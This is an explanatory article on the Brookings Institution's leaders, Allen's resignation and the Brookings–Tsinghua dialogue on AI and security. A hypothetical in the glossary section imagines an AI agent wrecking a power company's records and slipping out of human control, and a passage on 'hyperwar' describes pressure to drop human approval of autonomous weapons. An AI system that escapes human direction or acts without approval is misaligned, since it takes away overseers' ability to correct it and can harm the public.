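# The Brookings Institution's presidents and its work on AI security

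## Brookings, its presidents and who directs its AI work

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that researches public policy and tries to inform policymakers. It dates from 1916 and describes its research as nonpartisan. Most of its scholars write about economics, cities, development and American government. A smaller group covers international security, and since October 2019 some of them have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Four people have led Brookings since 2002: Strobe Talbott, John Allen, Amy Liu (as interim president) and Cecilia Rouse, the current president.

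### Money and programs

Brookings took in $105.9 million and spent $105.2 million in the year to June 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Gifts, grants and contracts made up $78.2 million of the income. Donors restricted about two-thirds of that sum, which usually means tying it to a purpose or a period. Another $23 million came from investments. Brookings calculates this yearly draw by adding 70% of the previous year's spending, adjusted for inflation, to 30% of a sum equal to 5% of the investments' market value. Because the larger part is based on the previous year's figure, a fall in the markets affects the budget gradually.

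Some of the donors have an obvious interest in AI policy. Between July 2024 and June 2025, Amazon gave between $500,000 and $1 million, Meta between $250,000 and $500,000, and Microsoft and the chip designer Qualcomm between $100,000 and $250,000 each. The arms maker Northrop Grumman and Taiwan's representative office in Washington each gave between $250,000 and $500,000. Taiwan's contribution is relevant because Brookings also talks to Beijing. Brookings does not grant anonymity to companies or governments, so these names are public. The donor list gives amounts but not purposes, so it doesn't show whether any of this money paid for work on AI. Even at the top of its range, Amazon's contribution was less than 1.3% of the year's total.

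Five research programs carry out most of Brookings' work, each led by a vice president. The names below come from Brookings' *Leadership* page as of June 2026 and, for Foreign Policy and Brookings Metro, from a February 2026 list in Ballotpedia's *Brookings Institution*.

| Program | Spending, year to June 2025 | Vice president and director |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Studies | $22.5 million | Ben Harris |
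| Global Economy and Development | $20.3 million | Brahima Sangafowa Coulibaly |
| Foreign Policy | $15.4 million | Suzanne Maloney |
| Governance Studies | $14.1 million | Camille Busette |
| Brookings Metro | $12.8 million | Robert Puentes |

The Foreign Policy program covers international security, runs the dialogue with Tsinghua, and accounts for about 17% of Brookings's program spending. Brookings's accounts have no separate line for AI, so there is no public figure for its AI spending.

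### What a president decides

The president reports to a board of trustees, most of them current or former business executives and investors. The board appoints the president and is responsible for the institution's leadership, its finances and its "scholarly independence", in the words of Brookings' *Board of Trustees* page. The president oversees everything else.

Presidents choose the people who run the programs. Talbott announced that Bruce Jones, a specialist in international security, would head Foreign Policy, Brookings reported. Allen later gave the same job to Maloney, who had been doing it on an interim basis, and said in Brookings' announcement that he was "very pleased to promote her". A president can also change what a program studies. Kermit Gordon, who led Brookings until his death in 1976, widened its foreign policy research to include national security and defence, according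 to the encyclopedia article *Brookings Institution*. Without that decision, Brookings might not have a program suited to work on AI and nuclear weapons.

Each vice president directs the scholars and research centers of one program, but the scholars reach their own conclusions. Brookings publications represent the views of their authors, not those of the institution, its management or its other scholars. When a Brookings paper proposes a rule for AI in nuclear command, its publication does not mean that the president or the head of Foreign Policy endorses the rule. Restricted gifts further limit a president's influence, because money that a foundation gives for research on schools cannot be spent on AI. A president therefore influences AI work mostly indirectly, through appointments, institution-wide projects and the third of contributions that comes without restrictions.

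### The presidents since 2002

Strobe Talbott, president from 2002 to 2017, came to the job from journalism and diplomacy. As a student at Oxford, where he shared lodgings with Bill Clinton, he helped translate Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's leaked memoirs for Time magazine. He then spent 21 years at Time, writing mainly about relations between Washington and Moscow, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Strobe Talbott, former Time magazine reporter and deputy secretary of state* (2026). His books from that period include two histories of American-Soviet arms control talks, *Endgame* (1979) and *Deadly Gambits* (1984). Under President Clinton he became deputy secretary of state, shaped policy towards Russia and the other former Soviet states, and negotiated with India after its 1998 nuclear tests. While at Brookings he chaired the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board.

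The obituary does not explain how the trustees chose Talbott or mention AI. Darrell West, who then headed Governance Studies, published a paper on robots and employment in 2015, while Talbott was president. But there is little sign that AI was a priority of his presidency, and the talks with Tsinghua began two years after he left. He is connected to them only by name, through the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, one of the two research centers that lead the dialogue. Talbott died on 26 November 2026, aged 80, and Brookings marked his death with a collection of tributes, *Reflecting on Strobe Talbott* (2026).

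John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, was president from November 2017 until he resigned in June 2022.

The trustees then appointed Amy Liu, a staff member who had headed Brookings Metro, as interim president. She served from July 2022 to January 2024. Brookings's AI work seems to have continued without disruption during her eighteen months. Maloney, whom Allen had appointed, ran Foreign Policy before, during and after Liu's term, and the dialogue with Tsinghua, which also began under Allen, continued into the next presidency. The board's co-chairs thanked Liu for "the continued excellence of Brookings's work". She stayed at Brookings, which by May 2024 listed her as a presidential advisor and senior fellow.

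The choice of Cecilia Rouse is better documented. A board committee searched for candidates, the full board approved her, and Brookings (2023) announced the appointment on 28 June 2023, six months before she started. It called her the ninth president since 1916, a count that leaves out Liu. Rouse is a labour economist who works on the economics of education. She had taught at Princeton since 1992 and was dean of its school of public and international affairs from 2012 to 2021. From 2021 to 2023 she chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House body that advises the president on economic policy, and was the first Black economist to do so.

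Rouse's record on AI is thin. On her appointment she named "the unknown bounds of our technology" among the challenges of the age, after the climate, polarisation and economic insecurity, but did not mention AI by name. Her letter in the 2025 annual report mentions AI once, as a tool that helps Brookings see where its research reaches people and where that reach turns into influence. In their own letter, the board's co-chairs, Glenn Hutchins and Suzanne Nora Johnson, expect AI to speed up research and sharpen analysis, but they too are writing about Brookings' use of it. Neither letter discusses AI as a danger. Her official Brookings biography, *Cecilia Elena Rouse*, lists posts in economics and education and none in technology. In December 2024 she led a small group of scholars to Japan and Taiwan, where they met Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, but Brookings' account of the trip does not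 mention AI.

Rouse's appointments are more informative than her statements. In September 2025 Diana Burley, a cybersecurity expert, became senior vice president of research, responsible for research quality, scholars' careers and projects involving several scholars. She came from American University, where she had been in charge of research since 2020 and had also led an institute for cyber and economic security. Before that, she directed a 26-member cybersecurity research consortium at George Washington University. Her appointment puts someone with a technical security background in charge of research standards across all five programs. In the announcement (Brookings, 2025), Rouse praised Burley's range of skills and her commitment to "excellence, innovation, and collaboration". Neither of them mentioned AI, so there is little basis for calling it an AI appointment. Brookings still listed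 Burley in the post in its directory of experts in July 2026.

### Who directs AI work now

Several people share responsibility for AI at Brookings. Elham Tabassi has the title that comes closest to covering all of it, as director of the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, which works across the whole institution. She arrived during Rouse's presidency from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, where she had been chief AI advisor. Brookings credits her with writing the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of the AI systems they build or use. Brookings says the initiative focuses on standards that make AI more transparent and those who govern it more accountable. The initiative has also led the adoption of what the annual report calls a shared vision for AI policy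 work. Tabassi still held the post in April 2026, when she opened an event on AI and economic data with Stanford University's AI Index, according to the transcript from Brookings (2026).

The Foreign Policy program handles work on AI and war. Its Talbott Center, under the defence scholar Michael O'Hanlon, and its John L. Thornton China Center, under Ryan Hass, lead the dialogue with Tsinghua. The China Center hired Jonathan Czin, a former US intelligence officer, in 2024 (Brookings, *Jonathan Czin is Appointed the Michael H. Armacost Chair in Foreign Policy*, 2024). He and Hass were both still publishing through the program in November 2026, according to its Brookings page. In its annual report, Brookings credits the two centers for the dialogue, not Tabassi's initiative.

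Maloney heads the Foreign Policy program. The Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, held an online discussion on 21 October 2026, and its event notice, Miller, Maloney and Sadjadpour (2026), *The State and Fate of America's War with Iran*, lists her as vice president and director of Foreign Policy at Brookings. Brookings's own leadership page of June 2026 has no entry for the post, but that is almost certainly a fault in the list. The page also omits the head of Brookings Metro and Burley, whom the directory still included a month later, and an earlier version, from May 2024, omits Maloney although she held the job at the time. Her own research is on Iran and energy in the Persian Gulf, so the specialist knowledge of AI and China is a level below her, with Hass, O'Hanlon and their colleagues.

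Governance Studies deals with AI mainly as a matter for domestic law and regulation. West once led Brookings' *AI Governance* there, a series of papers in which scholars from inside and outside the institution proposed remedies for problems AI creates in fields such as health care and finance. Nicol Turner Lee directs the program's Center for Technology Innovation. She co-led the first report on AI and risk management for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets. Scholars at the center have written about biased algorithms and AI-generated political advertising. One of them, Chinasa Okolo, who has since left, contributed three sections to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

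The program's main international project on AI is the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence. Brookings set it up with the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, to bring together officials and experts from the United States, the European Union and several allied countries to look for ways to make their AI rules compatible. China is not included. Cameron Kerry, a visiting fellow, and Joshua Meltzer, a senior fellow, led the forum. In early 2025 they sent the Trump administration recommendations for its AI Action Plan, and according to the annual report, updated White House memos on how agencies buy AI reflected their advice. This doesn't show that their advice influenced the memos, which came out on 3 April 2025, less than three weeks after the deadline for comments on the plan. The administration had many advisers and could have got the same ideas elsewhere.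 Brookings describes the two men's leadership in the past tense, so it is unclear whether the forum still meets.

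## John Allen's AI programme and his 2022 resignation

Of the four people who have led Brookings since 2002, only John Allen has written about AI at length. As a four-star general, he commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, and he joined Brookings as a senior fellow before becoming president. According to a biography in NSI's *AI Will Change War*, his first degree, from the US Naval Academy, was in operations analysis, the mathematical study of military decisions. He wrote about the speed of future wars with one co-author and about the regulation of AI at home with another.

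### Hyperwar

Allen's work on AI began with war. In 2017, before his presidency, he and Amir Husain, chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. They use "hyperwar" to mean a war in which machines make most of the decisions. Their scenarios include swarms of autonomous weapons that find the weak points in a target and attack without a human decision, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). The word dates back at least to the Second World War, when it meant fighting in several theatres at once, according to MeriTalk's *Does U.S. Have the AI Smarts for the Coming Hyperwar* (2018).

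Their argument builds on the "OODA loop", a standard military model in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Whoever completes the loop faster can act before the opponent has worked out what is happening. People have always set the pace, because someone had to interpret the information and give an order. AI can do both. The loop could therefore take almost no time, according to NSI's (2021) summary of a talk the two men gave to a Pentagon programme. In an article on the same theme, Husain and Allen expect "the minimization of human decision-making" in most of the processes of waging war.

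Machines could end up in charge even if nobody wants that. If one army's systems react in a fraction of a second, an enemy that waits for an officer's approval will lose the exchange, so both sides have a reason to stop requiring approval.

It is less clear how the United States should respond. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) say that the technology has nearly arrived and that the armed forces must now reorganise to adopt safer, more explainable AI and keep their competitive edge. In a hyperwar, however, nobody has time to read an explanation. Explainable systems would help engineers before a battle and investigators after it, but they would not give an officer time to intervene during the fighting. Husain also ran an AI company, so he had a commercial interest in armed forces adopting the technology.

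### *Turning Point* and the AI initiative

Allen's other subject was domestic policy. West and Allen (2020) wrote *Turning Point* for readers who knew little about AI and perhaps feared it. The book's message was that the rules and principles people adopt will determine where the technology goes, according to *Why the world is at a turning point with artificial intelligence* (2020), Brookings' notice for an online discussion of the book.

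The publisher's summary lists ten recommendations. West and Allen want ethical principles for AI, stronger government oversight, advisory boards at federal agencies and a definition of when a company is to blame for harm. Outside auditors would check algorithms for bias, and insurance would cover some of the risks. They also want tighter privacy rules, a wider range of people deciding how to use AI, penalties for malicious uses, and early action on its effects on jobs. The recommendations hardly touch on hyperwar. The penalties might address some security threats, but none of the ten deals specifically with autonomous weapons or agreements between governments. Allen pursued those issues elsewhere, including through the Tsinghua dialogue, which he helped to start with the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying.

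Before Tabassi, Chris Meserole, a fellow in the Foreign Policy program, directed Brookings' Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, according to Lawfare's *Chris Meserole*. He seems to have been its deputy director earlier. It is unclear how much of the initiative was Allen's own doing.

The initiative outlasted him. Brookings was still listing new work under its name in January 2025, including a piece by Molly Kinder and colleagues, and at the end of that month Brookings (2025) announced Tabassi's appointment as director. She also became a senior fellow in Global Economy and Development, whereas Meserole had belonged to Foreign Policy, so the initiative's leadership has moved away from the program that works on war. The earlier mission statement referred to "good governance of transformative new technologies". The current one, in Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence and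 Emerging Technology*, puts measurement first because "we cannot govern what we cannot measure", an emphasis that suits Tabassi's background at a standards agency.

### The trip to Doha

The events that led to Allen's resignation took place before he became president of Brookings. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states blockaded Qatar, which they accused of ties to terrorist groups. President Trump at first appeared to take their side, although Qatar hosts a large American base. Allen, then a fellow at Brookings, flew to Doha for a weekend and met the emir. Richard Olson, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, and Imaad Zuberi, a businessman and political donor who paid for the travel, went with him.

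There are two accounts of why Allen went. In 2021 Mother Jones reported that H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser, had sent Allen and Olson to help calm the crisis. The magazine had seen emails in which Allen briefed McMaster before and after the trip and passed on Qatari views and requests for meetings. Allen told McMaster he had the Qatari leaders' trust "at several levels". He did not mention Zuberi, whom he had asked to help with the journey. Zuberi, who hoped to win a contract to modernise Qatar's armed forces, had met Allen days earlier about possible consulting work but never hired him. Prosecutors later said Zuberi was secretly lobbying for Qatar at the time.

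The FBI's account is much less favourable to Allen. In April 2022 it asked a federal court in California for a warrant to search his electronic data. Someone apparently filed the 77-page application publicly by mistake, and the Associated Press reported its contents on 7 June. The details below come from that report, carried by Michigan Public as *FBI seizes retired general's data related to Qatar lobbying* (2022). They are an investigator's allegations in support of a search, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

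According to the FBI, Allen lobbied the White House for Qatar. On 9 June 2017 he wrote to McMaster that the Qataris were "asking for some help" and wanted a US statement calling on all sides to "act with restraint". Rex Tillerson, the secretary of state, did call for an easing of the blockade and no further escalation. The FBI treated this as the result Qatar had asked for, but the State Department had its own reasons to want calm around an American base. The FBI alleged that in Doha Allen advised the Qataris to use every kind of information operation, including "black" ones, which are usually covert and sometimes illegal. After the trip he and Olson allegedly lobbied members of Congress, especially supporters of a resolution linking Qatar to terrorist financing. Ted Lieu, one of those they approached, could not recall Allen's exact words but had the impression he was there to support Qatar's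 position.

The FBI alleged that before the trip Allen suggested a $20,000 "speaker's fee", although he was not giving a speech, and a longer-term arrangement afterwards. Zuberi bought him a first-class ticket, but the FBI found no sign that anyone paid the fee, and Allen's spokesman said nobody had. The FBI also alleged that Allen was pursuing at least one multimillion-dollar deal with the Qatari government for a company on whose board he sat, and that he did not disclose this to the US officials he was lobbying.

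Allen also allegedly gave the FBI a "false version of events" in a 2020 interview and failed to hand over relevant emails that a grand jury had demanded.

Allen denied ever working as an agent of Qatar. He said he had wanted to prevent a war that would put American troops at risk, and his spokesman said he had cooperated voluntarily with the investigation.

Brookings put Allen on leave the day after the first report, and he resigned on Sunday 12 June, according to the Associated Press article *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar* (Suderman and Mustian, 2022). In his letter he wrote of a "heavy heart" and did not mention the allegations. *Brookings president resigns after being accused of illegally lobbying for Qatar* (Clifton, 2022) reports that Brookings thanked him for leading it through the pandemic, and that a spokesperson said he had resigned so that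 the institution could work "without distraction". The board's co-chairs told staff and supporters that the integrity and objectivity of Brookings's scholarship were its principal assets. Investigators accused nobody else at Brookings but alleged that Allen had used his Brookings email account for the lobbying.

### What FARA requires

The law at issue was the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938. It allows people to lobby for a foreign government but requires them to register with the Justice Department, so that officials and the public know whom the lobbyists represent. The maximum sentence for breaking it is five years in prison, which Zuberi received on his FARA count, according to the Justice Department's *Recent FARA Cases*.

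The duty to register applies only to people who try to influence US policy or opinion "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, such as a government (statute quoted in Grassley, Cornyn and colleagues, 2022). Genuine academic work is exempt.

Allen plainly tried to influence policy, since he asked the White House for a particular statement, and that is hard to describe as scholarship. It is less clear whose request he was acting on. If McMaster sent him and he reported what the Qataris wanted, he was a go-between for his own government. If he pressed for the statement because Qatar had asked him to, he probably had to register. His email to McMaster fits both versions, because a go-between would also report that the Qataris were asking for help. Both may be true if he went on behalf of the White House and began acting for Qatar along the way. The unpaid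 fee does not settle the question, because a request is enough under the statute's wording, although payment would have made the relationship easier to prove. For a criminal case, prosecutors would also have needed to show that he knowingly broke the law. The FBI agent wrote that there was "substantial evidence" of this, but no jury considered it.

### How the cases ended

On 31 January 2023 Allen's lawyer, David Schertler, said that the Justice Department had closed the investigation and would not bring charges. The department declined to comment, but *Feds drop lobbying probe of retired general, lawyer says* (Suderman and Mustian, 2023) cites an unnamed law enforcement official who confirmed the decision. According to Mallonee, in *Justice Department closes foreign lobbying investigation into retired Marine general*, Schertler said there would be no charges under FARA "or any other law",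 which would also cover the alleged false statements and missing emails. Schertler called the damage to Allen's reputation unfair. The department gave no public reasons. It may have doubted the facts or only its chances in court, where it had recently lost some prominent foreign lobbying cases.

The Hill's *DOJ closes investigation into retired general accused of secretly lobbying for Qatar* reports that Olson pleaded guilty on 3 June 2022, four days before the allegations against Allen became public, after demanding that prosecutors tell him why they had not charged Allen. Olson's offences were a false ethics form and a breach of the "revolving door" law, which bars senior officials, for a year after they leave office, from helping a foreign government influence US policy. He had retired in November 2016, so the Doha trip fell within that year. He was easier to prosecute than Allen because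 the law covers any such official who aids or advises a foreign government with intent to influence US officials, whether or not the government requested it. He admitted helping Qatar in the Gulf crisis and in its campaign for a US customs post at Doha's airport, and he had deleted relevant emails. The Justice Department's *Former Ambassador and U.S. Special Representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan* records that a judge sentenced him in September 2023 to three years' probation and a fine of $93,350.

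In February 2021 a judge gave Zuberi a far heavier sentence, 12 years in prison, for a FARA violation, tax evasion, illegal campaign contributions and obstruction of justice. The Justice Department's *Political Donor Sentenced to 12 Years in Prison* describes schemes involving Bahrain and Sri Lanka and does not mention Qatar, so his conviction provides little evidence about Allen. President Trump commuted the sentence in May 2025. That October a second order, *Executive Grant of Clemency* (Trump, 2025), reduced it to time served and cancelled any remaining fines and restitution.

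### Qatar's money

Brookings' own ties to Qatar began ten years before the Doha trip. In January 2007 it agreed with the Qatari foreign ministry to set up the Brookings Doha Center, and Qatar gave $5 million for the first three years. Clifton reports that its gifts totaled tens of millions of dollars over 14 years. Allen decided in 2019 to take no new Qatari donations, as part of a wider move away from money from undemocratic governments, according to *Brookings thought it was done with bad press about Qatari money*. The funding ended in 2021, and the Doha center separated from Brookings the same year. It is now the Middle East Council on Global Affairs. Allen's 2019 decision cannot show what he was doing in 2017, though it seems inconsistent with the idea that he was working for Qatar.

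One of critics' two main complaints was self-censorship. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at the Doha center, told The New York Times in 2014 that his job interviewer had said he could not criticise the Qatari government in his papers. He said members of Congress who relied on Brookings reports were "not getting the full story". This is one man's recollection, but it describes an explicit condition, and readers could not detect its effects by checking what the center published.

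The other complaint, made in August 2022 by Grassley, Cornyn and two other Republican senators, was that Qatar had significant control over the center and that Brookings itself should register under FARA. They based this on the 2007 agreement, which required the center's director to consult the ministry regularly and submit a yearly budget and programme of work to it. Submitting a plan is different from taking orders, though these terms do give a donor more say than a scholar would like. The statute's wording on funding is also narrower than the senators suggest. Brookings would have had to register only if it acted at the order, request or direction of Qatar, or of a body that Qatar largely paid for.

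Brookings replied that such terms are standard in agreements between nonprofits and their donors and that the relationship was not improper. Think tank executives had similarly insisted to The New York Times in 2014 that money never compromised their research. That is hard to prove either way, but the damage to Brookings' reputation is easier to see. After the FBI inquiry became public, Benjamin Wittes, a Brookings scholar who edits Lawfare, had to deny that the site represented Qatar and said it had never received Qatari support.

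No published evidence connects the affair to Brookings' AI research. The alleged lobbying concerned a blockade and came before *Turning Point* and the talks with Tsinghua. Qatar's donations did go to the foreign-policy side of Brookings, which opened the Tsinghua dialogue in October 2019, about two years before the funding ended, but there is no sign that Qatar paid for the talks or took an interest in them. A link between the business deal and AI in general is harder to rule out, because the Associated Press did not name the company on whose board Allen sat. Even if the company sold AI, the deal would have been Allen's private business, from before he ran Brookings.

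## The dialogue on AI and security with Tsinghua University

The talks that Allen helped to start have gone on for more than four years since he resigned. They are an example of Track II diplomacy, in which experts and former officials from different countries meet unofficially and bind no government. Track I means official talks between governments. Brookings' partner at Tsinghua is the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). By June 2026 the two had held 14 rounds, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

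Governments tolerate Track II because it carries little risk for them. If an official suggests a limit on military AI, the other side may treat it as an offer, but both governments can ignore the same suggestion from a professor. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part for Brookings, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He compares the dialogue to a UN expert group on cybersecurity he took part in, whose conclusions governments could adopt or reject. Officials also don't have time to sit through 100 hours of discussion or write a 50-page study of every question, so they depend on outsiders who do.

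### How the talks began

At a public event in January 2025, participants gave several accounts of how the dialogue began, recorded in a rough automated transcript (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, traced it to a conference at Tsinghua in July 2019 that included a session on AI. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could discuss AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the talks while at Brookings, dated the idea to about 2018. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) credits Fu and Allen, and mistakenly calls Allen an admiral. These accounts are compatible, since staff could have prepared the talks before the two leaders agreed to them.

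Meserole and his colleagues feared an arms race. AI had just beaten the best human players at the board game Go, and people in Washington and Beijing were talking about a race for military AI. In such a race, each country builds weapons because the other does, and if neither knows what the other intends, they can end up in a war that neither wanted. There was almost no communication between the two capitals on the subject. Meserole thought it better to start with two countries than with a global forum, because rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and later extended to other countries.

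Two private organizations have paid for the meetings: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo. At the event, Forrest called for AI to spare civilians in war and argued that it could help prevent war altogether. Kahl reminded the audience that speakers' views were their own.

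Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration and had headed the US delegation for about two years by January 2025. Hass, of the China Center, worked on China in the Obama White House. Melanie Sisson, of the Foreign Policy program, wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* with other members of both delegations. On the Chinese side, Xiao has taken part since the first round. CISS can also call on more than 20 experts who contribute without attending every meeting.

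### What happens in a round

The teams meet in neutral countries, and they met online during the pandemic. For the first few years they published nothing about the talks, which Meserole thinks made it easier to speak freely. Dinners and side conversations helped too. Xiao and Zhu say that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst. The pace has since slowed a little, with a twelfth round in Munich in February 2025 and only two more by June 2026.

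Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the most useful ones covered the ways AI can fail. If American planners believe that China does not understand these failures, they will expect it to skip safety tests, which gives them a reason to skip their own to avoid falling behind. The memos showed that experts on both sides knew about the risks. Meserole believes this helped answer people who wanted to rush unfinished systems into service, although he did not name anyone who changed their mind.

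Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the exercises. She started with short written scenarios, including one about AI and nuclear weapons, and later moved to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. A typical game began with an accident involving an AI-enabled weapon. Schneider never told the players whose weapon it was, so nobody had to defend their own country. Sometimes the Chinese side wrote the scenarios, and each side's choices showed the other what it feared most. According to Xiao and Zhu, other scenarios covered autonomous systems in space and the deep sea, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

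The participants also disagreed about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in general. The Chinese experts were more doubtful that it would arrive soon. Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, said in 2025 that current methods would not lead to it, while Xiao said that scientists in China were divided. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs mattered more than the technical answer, because a leader who believes a machine is as capable as a general may let it make a general's decisions.

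### The two glossaries

The dialogue has mostly published definitions. Early on, the teams found that they could not tell whether they disagreed or were using the same words differently. Xiao was encouraged that the five official nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of discussion.

Brookings and CISS agreed on a list of terms, and each side wrote its own definitions. They produced two unofficial glossaries that often differ, though Forrest has called the result a "common glossary" and China Daily calls it a shared one. Xiao and Zhu write of "consensus on 25 terms", which seems to mean consensus on which terms to define. The Chinese text, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 25 numbered entries and draws on Chinese technical standards, military reference books and a government paper for the UN. The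 American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), relies heavily on Pentagon documents.

Both sides have since added terms about risk. At the Munich round in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added one more in January 2026, almost certainly "loss of control".

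The entries for "meaningful human control" show why the differences matter. In the American glossary it has three parts:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that its use is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that they can control it effectively.

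CISS notes that the phrase comes from scholars and is not an official military term. It takes the phrase to mean that a person confirms the machine's work at critical points, such as during target verification and just before a strike.

Suppose the two governments promise to keep all armed drones under "meaningful human control" but leave the phrase undefined. The United States launches a drone that circles over a battlefield, then finds and destroys an enemy radar without human approval. The officer who launched it knew the area, the kind of target and the drone's test record. An American lawyer could argue that the launch was an informed decision and met the promise. Under the Chinese definition, the strike would break the promise because nobody confirmed the target beforehand.

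Suppose China builds a system that shows an operator a new target every few seconds, and the operator approves each one without time to check it. That could satisfy the Chinese definition, since a person confirmed every strike, but it would fail the American one, because the operator did not know enough to judge whether the attack was lawful. Each country could accuse the other of cheating while believing it had kept its word.

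Negotiators could require both informed decisions and confirmation before each strike. The United States would then lose a drone that can work when the enemy jams its radio link, and China would have to slow its system down. Inspectors would also find confirmation easier to check, because a button press leaves a record but doesn't show whether the operator understood the target. American negotiators might prefer to avoid the phrase. The Pentagon's own rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require anyone to confirm a strike at a particular moment.

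### The official talks

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. On 5 April 2024 Brookings published *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, in which Hass and Kahl described what the unofficial dialogue had done so far and suggested an agenda. Both teams, they wrote, accepted that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and remain under appropriate human oversight, and that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

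They wanted officials to discuss how to prevent an AI system from setting off an unintended escalation. They also wanted talks on AI that could help attackers damage hospitals, dams and power grids or release dangerous pathogens, and on deepfake videos that interfere in the other country's politics. Such talks might lead to confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as a notification or a shared definition, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Xiao and Zhu, writing the same month, expected the governments to find general AI governance easier to discuss than military AI.

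The official talks opened in Geneva in May 2024. In the CISS collection of June 2026, Sun Chenghao calls the meeting "a cautious but meaningful step". Hass has called it "shambolic". He says the diplomats had not prepared it, so the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. The Biden administration did not hold another meeting, but Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

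Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. That summer Edelman and Xiao appeared together at a UN conference in Geneva, although their dialogue had once avoided publicity. Edelman said the dialogue rested on "mutual interest", not trust. He thought both governments were worried about non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. People at the conference suggested an international agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy, but Edelman doubted that an international body could keep up with the technology when governments were already struggling.

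Hass advised both governments to agree on an agenda before they met again. They seem to have prepared more this time. Official teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's side was also proposing a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security.

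During the visit, the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence".

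A bigger problem for the AI incident channel is deciding what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The two sides could easily differ on this too, as their glossaries show. Brookings defines "loss of control" as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers a system that fails to pursue the goals people intended. If an AI agent wrecked a power company's records and engineers switched it off within a minute, that would be a loss of control under the CISS definition but probably not under the Brookings one. CISS even includes extremists learning from an AI model how to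 make weapons of mass destruction. If the channel's rules referred only to "loss of control", China might expect a warning that American officials did not think they had to give.

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting on 19 November, Trump said the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The next day Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military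 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring human "control", and would not by itself settle the case of the radar-hunting drone.

It is unclear whether the session of the official dialogue due in November took place. Trump and Bessent described a conversation between the presidents, not a working session of officials, and neither mentioned any result from such a session. Brookings scheduled an online discussion of the dialogue and the AI incident channel, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for 23 November, but there seems to be no published account of what the speakers said.

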